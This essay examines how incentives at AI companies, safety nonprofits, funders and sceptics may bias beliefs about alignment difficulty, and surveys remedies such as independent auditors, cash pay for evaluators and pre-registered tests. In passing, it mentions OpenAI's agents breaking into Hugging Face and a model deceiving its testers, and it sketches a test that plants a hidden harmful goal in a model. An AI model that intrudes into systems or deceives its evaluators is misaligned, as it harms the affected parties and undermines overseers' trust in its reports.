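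Coxon and Zarkesh both thought Anthropic distrusted its competitors too much. Coxon told Mills that the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped justify pushing ahead. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the men worked at Anthropic during the same summer and Zarkesh published his letter more than two months after Coxon's widely read interviews.

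### People who stayed

Some researchers who stayed at Anthropic share Coxon's view of the danger but draw different conclusions from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted public replies from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger had worked on these problems long before anyone got rich from language models.

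Employees have good reasons to stay. Bengio concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public does. Someone who leaves loses access to unreleased models, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. Coxon interpreted his colleagues' decision to stay as something close to resignation. He thought they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. If one engineer's departure would not slow the company down, staying to do careful work could be the better choice even for someone who is very worried.

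People can also change their minds without resigning. A few hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure (reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Such changes attract much less attention than resignations, so outsiders are less likely to hear about them.

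Researchers who stay in a job and those who leave both have a reason to think they chose correctly, so neither decision shows whose judgment is biased. A record from before they took the job, such as Carlsmith's, would help more.

### Changes towards optimism

A safety researcher who comes to think alignment is easier also has something to lose, because their work looks less necessary and worried colleagues may think them complacent. If agreeing with one's peers is comfortable, as Herd argues, a safety institute can discourage optimism just as an AI company can discourage alarm.

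Bengio has become more hopeful in one respect. In 2023 he stressed that nobody knew how to control an AI agent. By October 2026 he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI that stays under human control. His reason was LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. His view is very close to the one that would flatter an independent researcher, that the problem is hard but their own method could solve it. The money makes LawZero more likely to carry out its plan, but it is not evidence that the method will succeed.

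Jan Leike's optimism suits his employer, but it rests partly on successful repairs to Claude models, and anyone could reasonably become more optimistic after such results.

Some of the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also lowered their catastrophe estimates, partly because governments had begun to react to AI. The report used aliases, which may have made it easier for participants to depart from their own side's views. The survey respondent who felt odd about giving 65% in 2021 found that social pressure can also push people towards optimism.

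Well-known resignations are a poor guide to how many researchers have become more optimistic about alignment. A researcher who decides that ordinary engineering will solve it can take another job without making a public warning, and few journalists would report the move.

### How much weight testimony can bear

Nobody can observe their own motivated reasoning while it happens. Bengio and Zarkesh inferred theirs later from what they had believed and what they had wanted. People who change their minds usually look for an explanation of why they were wrong before, and they may have lacked information rather than been biased. Those who conclude that they were biased are also relying on the same introspection that didn't reveal the bias at the time.

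Bengio's and Zarkesh's admissions are more credible because they are embarrassing. Bengio gained nothing obvious in 2023 by writing that he had looked the other way. The two accounts are good evidence that able, well-informed researchers can protect a belief because their work depends on it, even if both men misjudged the size of the effect.

These accounts can't show how common biased reasoning is. In an invented example, 50 people leave a company because they doubt its work, and 10 of them conclude that their reasoning had been biased. If one in five of those 10 publishes an account, but only one in fifty of the other 40 does, about 70% of the published accounts will describe bias, although only 20% of the people who left concluded that they had been biased. The 50 may also be quite unlike the colleagues who stayed.

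Money can also affect who speaks. Departing employees may have to sign an agreement not to criticise their company if they want to keep equity they have already earned, according to 不懂经. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes it less likely that he spoke for money, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

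Attention is another possible reward. Gizmodo pointed out that Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his statement, and that he had been at Anthropic for only months. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, so the size of a warning's audience doesn't show how much new evidence it contains.

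Readers can also read too much into a resignation letter. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. His remark is about failing to act on one's values, which can happen to someone whose beliefs about alignment are sound.

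## Incentives at advocacy groups, safety nonprofits and their funders

Researchers who leave an AI company for a nonprofit or a campaign group exchange one set of incentives for another. Campaign groups need donations, members and attention, which would all be harder to get if people stopped thinking AI was dangerous. Critics say this gives the groups a stake in the risk being high, and some accuse them of exaggerating it.

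### Who makes the charge

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Some people who want regulation share part of Sacks's worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking no rules were needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. If Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture,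 it had won little support by December 2026, when Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's latest proposals.

This first accusation is about a company's reasons for lobbying, so it doesn't fit a nonprofit that has no products to protect from competitors. It is also about a deliberate strategy, so even if true, it doesn't show what Anthropic's staff believe about alignment.

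*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's second accusation, against nonprofits, in which he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt. She traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype.

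Sacks claimed that the money had worked, citing polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is very weak evidence, because the two countries differ in far more than the activity of safety charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Extinction has since become a public concern too, at least when pollsters ask about it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

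*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some advocates act in their own interests or those of billionaire backers. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the same donors' money mostly supports a self-selecting community of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It also argues that nobody has a reliable technical route to safe AI, so funders who claim to choose tractable problems are breaking their own rule. Sacks thinks these donors overstate the danger, while the Jacobin article argues that they overstate what research can do about it. Both could be right, because a safety nonprofit would look most valuable if alignment were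 hard but tractable by its own method.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists rough estimates of what Coefficient Giving and ten other funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The shares in the table are percentages of the listed totals, about $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026.

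| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Six others | $29 million | 5% | $50 million | 3% |

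The bulletin counts some grants twice and has no 2026 estimate for two of the smallest funders. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These cover technical safety, security, and training and recruitment. Jacobin's figure for 2025, nearly $490 million, is higher because it includes other existential risks. By any of these counts, Coefficient supplied most of the money in 2025.

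Some larger totals in circulation are misleading. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, reported that a network of "doomer" donors centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, called the New York Post's account of this report deceptive. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these donors, had counted a little over $1 billion. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, including grants for global health and farm animals, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes a lot of spending on global health.

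Very few people decide on each grant. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Researchers who depend on such decisions have an incentive to avoid sounding unreasonable to a handful of grantmakers.

The same funder supports some of the research on biased beliefs about AI. It paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and its staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Critics can at least repeat Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts with published test scores. AI Impacts has received money from related sources. When critics raised this with Katja Grace, she told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that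 her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. Her essay is better evidence of independence than a denial would be, because it argues against the view her funders are known for.

### What the largest funder has said

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he was a bit sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI when he arrived more than a decade ago to work on global health. He summarised the original case for funding AI safety as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Applicants who put the chance of catastrophe at only 5% could still get money from a funder who reasons this way, as long as they can persuade the funder that their work would reduce that chance.

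Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, has also played down the value of public warnings. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argued that most concrete progress on worst-case risks comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, on things like chip export controls and technical research. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. Some people in the safety community complain that the organisation has been reluctant to fund anyone who tries to stop AI companies. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches, but that fund expects to provide only 2% of the 2026 total.

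Most of this money therefore rewards people who think the problem is serious and their work can help. Coefficient may choose people who already agree with it, so this doesn't show that any grantee changed a belief to get a grant.

Funders can also become attached to their past decisions. Berger now says the early bets on AI look "quite prescient", and the head of the AI programme writes that people who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct. After giving so much, they would find it awkward to conclude that the problem had been easy. But if they did, they could give the money to other causes. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put Coefficient's commitments to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. An alignment nonprofit has no other cause to turn to,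 and might have to close.

The source of the donations creates an incentive in the other direction. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices, because the next wave of donations will come largely from Anthropic and OpenAI equity. The OpenAI Foundation, third in the table, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. Coefficient has promised a malaria charity some future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*).

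A nonprofit with such donors needs people to worry about AI, but it also needs AI companies to prosper. If its staff came to think that only halting AI development would help, saying so could threaten their funding. Sacks's account of the donors omits this pressure.

### Low pay as a defence

People in the field often reply that nobody would choose AI safety work for the money. In an online discussion of the superforecasters' low estimates, one commenter wrote that safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to inflate the dangers. Another, baffled, answered that AI safety research wouldn't be among the thousand best careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. A critic responded that safety workers' jobs and standing still depend on the risk being high. Someone else thought status was a reasonable concern but job security wasn't, because other employers want the same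 skills.

Low pay is good evidence about why people enter the field, but much weaker evidence about how they reason afterwards. An engineer who turns down $600,000 a year at an AI company for $200,000 at a nonprofit was probably not looking for money. But having given up $400,000 a year, she would find it painful to learn that the work was unnecessary. If the boring-task experiment is a guide, a small salary may even strengthen the bias towards believing the work is needed. Low pay is also weaker evidence about the motives of campaign organisers and policy writers, many of whom would not earn much more elsewhere.

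The pay cut people take to work at safety nonprofits may be shrinking. Coefficient says it encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. If nonprofits catch up with other employers, more of their recruits may come for the pay. Comparing well-paid and badly paid safety researchers' beliefs about how hard alignment is would show whether pay matters, but people have so far argued about this without such a comparison.

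A fourth participant in the discussion objected that explanations from incentives are too easy to adapt to different views. They pointed out that AI developers profit from playing the risk down, and that anyone who works on nuclear war or climate change could be accused of the same kind of bias. They accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, but wanted more evidence than a motive.

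### Attention, members and fixed positions

Campaign groups need an audience as well as donors. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation into groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI destroying or subjugating humanity rather than taking people's jobs. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the safety movement is also paying for news coverage of AI.

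Alarming messages can come to dominate a movement even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose two campaign grots start with equal membership. Members of one put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and members of the other put it at 90%. The first group grows by 10% a year and the second, whose message spreads more easily, by 50%. After five years the second is nearly five times as large, and the average estimate across all members has risen from 50% to 76%, even though no existing member has changed their mind.

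A group with a fixed public position could show that it follows the evidence by changing its position when the evidence changes. MIRI has done this at least once, when it grew more pessimistic and moved away from the research it was known for. That change went against its interests at the time, but it was towards more alarm. MIRI would now have a lot to lose by becoming less alarmed, because in 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published a widely read book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In July 2026 Soares was still objecting to language that made the problem sound tractable, although Jan Leike had by then described how the repairs to Claude models made him more hopeful.

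Someone who expects dangerous systems to hide their faults, like Tom in the earlier example, should hardly change their estimate when repairs to today's models work, so barely changing it isn't clear evidence of a closed mind. But the same reasoning would lead a mistaken pessimist to discount most of the good news that could come from current models.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, is harder to assess because its name commits it to a demand rather than an estimate of risk. A member whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 50% to 10% could consistently keep campaigning, since a 10% chance would still be a very good reason to pause. Continued protests therefore don't show that members have ignored new evidence. Anyone whose estimate fell so low that a pause seemed pointless would probably leave, and the group's position would stay the same.

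### Attachment to a method or a reputation

Researchers can have a personal, non-financial stake in how hard alignment turns out to be. A university theorist, for example, might have argued for ten years that training can't reliably give an AI system the intended aims. If the argument failed, she would keep her salary but lose the idea she is known for. Her attachment to it would push her towards thinking alignment is out of reach. A colleague known for a method of repairing models would have a similar reason to think repairs will be enough.

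Wanting a reputation for a certain temperament creates a similar incentive. Herd noted that people can win respect for facing grim conclusions, but also for staying calm while others panic. Which of these earns more respect depends on the audience.

The same decision can lose someone money and gain them status, as when Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and gained an audience of millions. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this network helped to publicise his resignation. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere. If he is right that the worry came first, the attention can't have caused it. The resignation would also be weaker evidence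 that working at AI companies makes previously untroubled engineers worry.

### The incentives of sceptics

People who dismiss the risk also have reasons to want it to be small. According to Forlini, the Trump administration opposes AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China and thinks a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares have lifted. She describes its attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. Sacks comes from venture capital, where many firms have money in AI. In September 2026 he said of the growing concern, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, but that seems to have changed his view no more than the repairs to Claude changed Soares's. Someone who regards such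 incidents as ordinary security faults has no reason to change their view because of them.

The industry also backs campaign groups. Nathan Leamer, who runs one called Build American AI, told the New York Post that people spreading "AI doomerism" have no regard for the consequences, mainly that America will fall behind. Because his job is to make that case, his statement gives outsiders very little evidence about how hard alignment is, or even about what he privately thinks. The same is true of statements by a paid spokesperson at ControlAI.

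Academics who study present-day harms compete with the safety field for attention, and perhaps for grants. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction is a smokescreen for more urgent problems. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar argument about data centres and military AI. Grace answered that the different concerns together make a stronger case for care. A conflict over priorities doesn't show that either side has misjudged the probabilities. Many researchers probably chose to study discrimination or labour rights because they already thought these mattered more, which would be self-selection.

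Commentators can depend more directly on their audiences. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warns that billions of dollars will flow to a movement the essay calls a dangerous cult, and asks for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills. That is a tiny sum beside Coefficient's grants, but it could decide whether one writer continues. Torres worked among people who study existential risk before turning against the movement, so the change of view may well have come before the subscribers.

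The sceptics also disagree about who benefits. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry, whereas Sacks blames donors whose grantees want to restrain that industry. Both identify someone with a motive, but neither measures how that motive affected anyone's beliefs. The claims about money are easier to check. Jacobin took its figures for Coefficient's 2025 grants from a public database, so readers can verify them regardless of the magazine's politics.

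## Proposed checks on biased difficulty beliefs

Nearly everyone who knows much about alignment has some reason to prefer a particular answer about how hard it is, so readers who ignored everyone with a stake would have few informed opinions left. Proposed remedies would change how individuals reason, change the incentives institutions create, or help readers adjust other people's estimates for bias. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but almost always on subjects other than AI.

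### Arguing against oneself

Telling people about a bias doesn't seem to reduce it. In an earlier round of the lawsuit experiments, Babcock and colleagues told some participants that people in their position tend to favour their own side. This didn't change the size of the bias or the share of pairs who settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Teaching alignment researchers about motivated reasoning could likewise make them quicker to see it in their opponents but not in themselves.

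In a more demanding test, the researchers then had half of the participants write down the weaknesses of their own side after reading the case. Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs without the instruction. The two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $4,700, a gap small enough to be due to chance, compared with about $21,800 in the other group. Legal costs were half as high. The instruction also explained that people often overlook their own weaknesses, but explanation alone had failed before, so writing the list probably made the difference. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, but their course grades depended on how well they bargained.

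Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found a similar contrast in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, asking people to consider the opposite possibility corrected the bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that this can help experts too. A suggested value influenced experts' estimates less if they listed arguments against it before estimating.

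Hearing objections from an opponent seems to help less. The debaters kept their biased beliefs after an hour of opposing arguments, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views in eight weeks. Spamann (2024) cites a study of law students in a mock court competition, who still overestimated their own side after a median of more than 30 hours' work. People may take an objection more seriously when they have thought of it themselves, though none of these studies directly compared self-generated objections with an opponent's.

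When an alignment researcher reads that retraining stopped a model from deceiving its testers, she could ask how she would have rated the same experiment if the deception had continued. A survey could test whether one-sided thinking contributes to disagreement by asking a random half of its respondents to list the weaknesses of their view before giving a probability. If optimists and pessimists in that half gave more similar answers than those in the other half, one-sided thinking would explain part of their disagreement. It would be harder to show that their answers were also more accurate, because there is no known answer to compare them with.

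### Ranges, second estimates and reluctance

Herd ends *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* with advice for individuals, which he calls speculative. He recommends giving probabilities as ranges, such as 10–30% instead of "maybe 20%". This is meant to counter overconfidence, including the kind that other people add when they repeat a forecast. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding is a spread of dates, but people often restate it as "mid 2028".

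A narrow range can mean that someone has modelled the question thoroughly or that they are guessing at something others know well, so Herd suggests saying which is the case. Ranges also do little to correct a bias in one direction, since someone whose evidence supports 10% can say 25–35% and still sound modest.

To prevent double-counting, Herd proposes that people give two estimates, one based on their own view of the evidence and another that also takes other people's opinions into account. In the earlier example, Anna, Ben, Carla and David announced probabilities between 75% and 90% that alignment is hard, although they had only one result on each side. If they had published their own views separately, Anna would have said 75%, Ben and Carla 50%, and David 25%. Anyone combining those four figures would correctly get 50%.

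There is some evidence of the problem. Herd cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's guesses made both individual and average estimates worse, though the experiment didn't test the remedy. Herd says that few people use the remedy and that nobody can completely remove other people's influence from their own view. A researcher who learned the subject from her colleagues may not know which of her assumptions came from them.

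Herd also advises people to notice when they feel reluctant to engage with an argument, for example when they keep putting off a particular essay. He can often trace his own reluctance to his feelings about the people who make the argument, or to how much he would have to rethink if it were right. He says he doesn't know how often he catches an important bias this way.

Researchers may also stop reasoning as soon as they reach a comfortable conclusion. Each step may be sound, but they never reach the one that would have changed their answer. Deciding beforehand how long to spend on each side of the question would partly prevent this. All these habits take time away from alignment research, and Herd warns that they could make people who are already too modest underconfident.

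### Paying evaluators in cash

Scholl's proposal in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* addresses the conflict of interest that staff face when they judge whether a model is safe to release. A commenter liked it partly because it is simple enough that outsiders could learn something about a company from whether it adopted the idea.

In his reply to Scholl, Carlsmith distinguished several ways to keep safety staff from holding equity. A company could stop giving equity to anyone, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. It could also leave its pay system alone and expect safety staff to turn down their equity, which would mean a very large pay cut. He pointed out that lower pay would make safety work less attractive to strong researchers who care about both safety and money. Replacing equity with the same amount of cash avoids this problem and need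 not cost much. For 100 evaluators who each received $500,000 a year in equity, it would cost $50 million a year, which is very little for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

Neither Scholl nor Carlsmith mentioned a company that had tried this, and there is no direct evidence of how much it would help. Evaluators paid in cash would still work among colleagues with a financial stake in the release, and they might still want to keep their jobs.

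Another option is recusal, in which someone with a lot of equity could present evidence about a model but take no part in the decision to release it. This is difficult at a company where almost everyone holds equity, because the few people without a stake might also lack the authority to decide. Both reforms would mainly affect judgments about particular models, not private beliefs about how hard alignment is in the long run.

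### Auditors the company doesn't choose

An outside evaluator has no shares in the company, but may still depend on it for business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to remove that dependence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat, India, required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, and some paid less than it cost to take the measurements.

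The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency remeasured a random 20% of these auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were accurate. Auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system made them 80% less likely to do so, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator began changing its rules in response.

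Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for AI, where some changes would be much easier to copy than others. Governments could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier AI companies. Donations are a less independent source of money, because much of the next wave will come from AI company shares. A second team could repeat some of the tests, but it would need the same access to unreleased models.

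Adding outside evaluators could also make a company's own staff less careful. In four experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second adviser was available. A company's evaluators might similarly be more willing to approve a model they had doubts about if they expected METR to catch any serious problems.

Independent evaluation is a good check on safety claims about current models, but it affects difficulty beliefs only indirectly, by giving everyone more reliable evidence. A second team can measure the true level of pollution. Evaluators can similarly repeat a test of whether a model deceives people in a particular situation, but they can't measure how hard it will be to align systems that don't exist.

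### Disclosure of interests

Carlsmith disclosed his equity to readers, as researchers in medicine and economics disclose their funding. Disclosure is supposed to let people discount biased advice, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it could make the advice worse.

In their experiment, some students guessed the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They were advised by other students, who had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high, and the researchers told only some guessers about this incentive. The table gives the averages Cain reports in his dissertation. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

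| Average | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser unaware | Adviser gains from high guesses, guesser aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Guessers discounted the advice slightly more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to cancel out people's general tendency to underestimate the jars' value. Individual guesses varied more, so the typical error grew.

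Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead. In a later experiment on house prices, where people's estimates were more accurate to begin with, disclosure raised the average advice from about $236,000 to $255,000. Sah repeated this experiment and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the guesses. When she combined her results with the original ones, the guessers still earned less with disclosure.

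Other experiments have found different results. Sah's earlier work found that disclosure makes advice less biased in some settings. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* found no overall effect, and its advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure. It is therefore fairly well established that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and a potentially larger one that rewarded misleading advice. When the choice was secret, 63% took the conflicted payment. When they had to disclose it, only 33% did, and the share of advisees who answered accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who refused the conflicted payment gave ethical reasons.

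This suggests that AI companies could combine disclosure with Scholl's proposal by letting evaluators choose between cash and equity of similar value, and publishing each evaluator's choice. If equity is the only option, disclosure might only make evaluators feel less guilty.

Almost all the bias in the coin experiment was deliberate. Advisers who gained from high guesses privately valued the jars only about $1 more than the others did, a difference that could be due to chance. An employee who sincerely believes alignment is easy isn't deliberately exaggerating, so disclosure may not affect what she says.

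Readers also have trouble using disclosures. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) explain that people must know roughly how a conflict changes advice to discount it correctly, and often they don't. In one of their experiments, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But this seemed to work only if they received both together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Someone who reads that a researcher owns Anthropic shares usually has none of this help.

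### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders can become attached to the views behind their past grants, and people who disagree with those views have little reason to write long criticisms. Two funders tried to solve both problems with prizes.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which spent money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates. One estimate was a 15% chance that people would lose control of AI with catastrophic results if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never judged the main entries.

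Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and paid $225,000 to six winners. Most of them argued that the danger was smaller or more distant than people in the safety field tend to think. The judges said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they sometimes valued a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. They didn't publish how much their own estimates had changed. The organisation's spending on AI safety has since grown severalfold, so the sceptical essays didn't persuade it to leave the field. However, rapid AI progress could have outweighed any effect they had.

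The contest probably helped readers more than it helped the funder. It paid for sceptical arguments that might otherwise not have been written down, which partly corrects the skew that self-selection produces in the available arguments. It was a weaker test of open-mindedness, because the people whose beliefs were in question also picked the winners. A judge with a strong bias could sincerely find every opposing essay unconvincing. A future contest could publish each judge's estimates before and after reading and add some judges with no connection to the funder.

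### Evidence named in advance

A researcher who interprets each result only after seeing it can fit almost anything to an existing belief. Saying beforehand which results would count for or against that belief makes this harder. This check targets both motivated reasoning and confirmation bias.

Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2023 when it described easy, intermediate and hard scenarios. It treated which scenario was real as a question research could help answer, and said that in the hard scenario its job would be to warn the world. But it didn't specify which test results would change its view of which scenario was real.

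Chris Olah's graph later gave the scenarios memorable labels, which made disagreements easier to describe but did not provide the missing tests. When Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike drew different conclusions from Anthropic's evidence, neither contradicted an earlier commitment, because the company had never said what repairs like those to the Claude models would show. Hubinger has at least said that he expects the danger to be revealed by training on long tasks that reward gaining money and influence.

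To turn this into a test, people would need to state how likely each result is if alignment is easy and how likely it is if alignment is hard. In the earlier example, Maya and Tom both put the chance that alignment is easy at 50%, but they disagreed about whether successful retraining was evidence for it. If they had written down these likelihoods first, they would have known that the experiment couldn't resolve any disagreement between them.

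Maya and Tom could then look for a test whose results they would interpret the same way. Suppose one team secretly gives a model a harmful goal during long business tasks, and another team tries to find it. Maya and Tom might both think the second team has an 80% chance of success if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Success would then raise their probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 80%, and failure would lower it to 20%. Neither could later call an unwelcome result irrelevant without admitting they had changed their mind.

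The adversarial collaboration looked for shared tests of this kind, but none it found explained most of the disagreement. The most important questions may be about systems that nobody can safely build and test, but researchers could still name evidence that would bear on intermediate questions, such as whether repairs keep working as models take on longer tasks.

A company can also drop a commitment once it becomes burdensome. Shaya Zarkesh described how Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the example shows why someone outside the company should keep the record and decide whether a result has met the test.

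### Correcting a field's average for selection

Readers can adjust the estimates they hear, even if researchers follow none of this advice. In the earlier model, the median person in an informed population put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. People joined the safety field only if their estimate was above 19%, and averaging the field's estimates on the log-odds scale gave 34%. Self-selection caused the whole difference in the model, but some of the real difference probably reflects what people in the field have learned.

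Let s be the share of the log-odds gap that comes from better evidence. A reader who accepts the population's median as a starting point can then calculate:

corrected log-odds = population's log-odds + s × (field's log-odds − population's log-odds).

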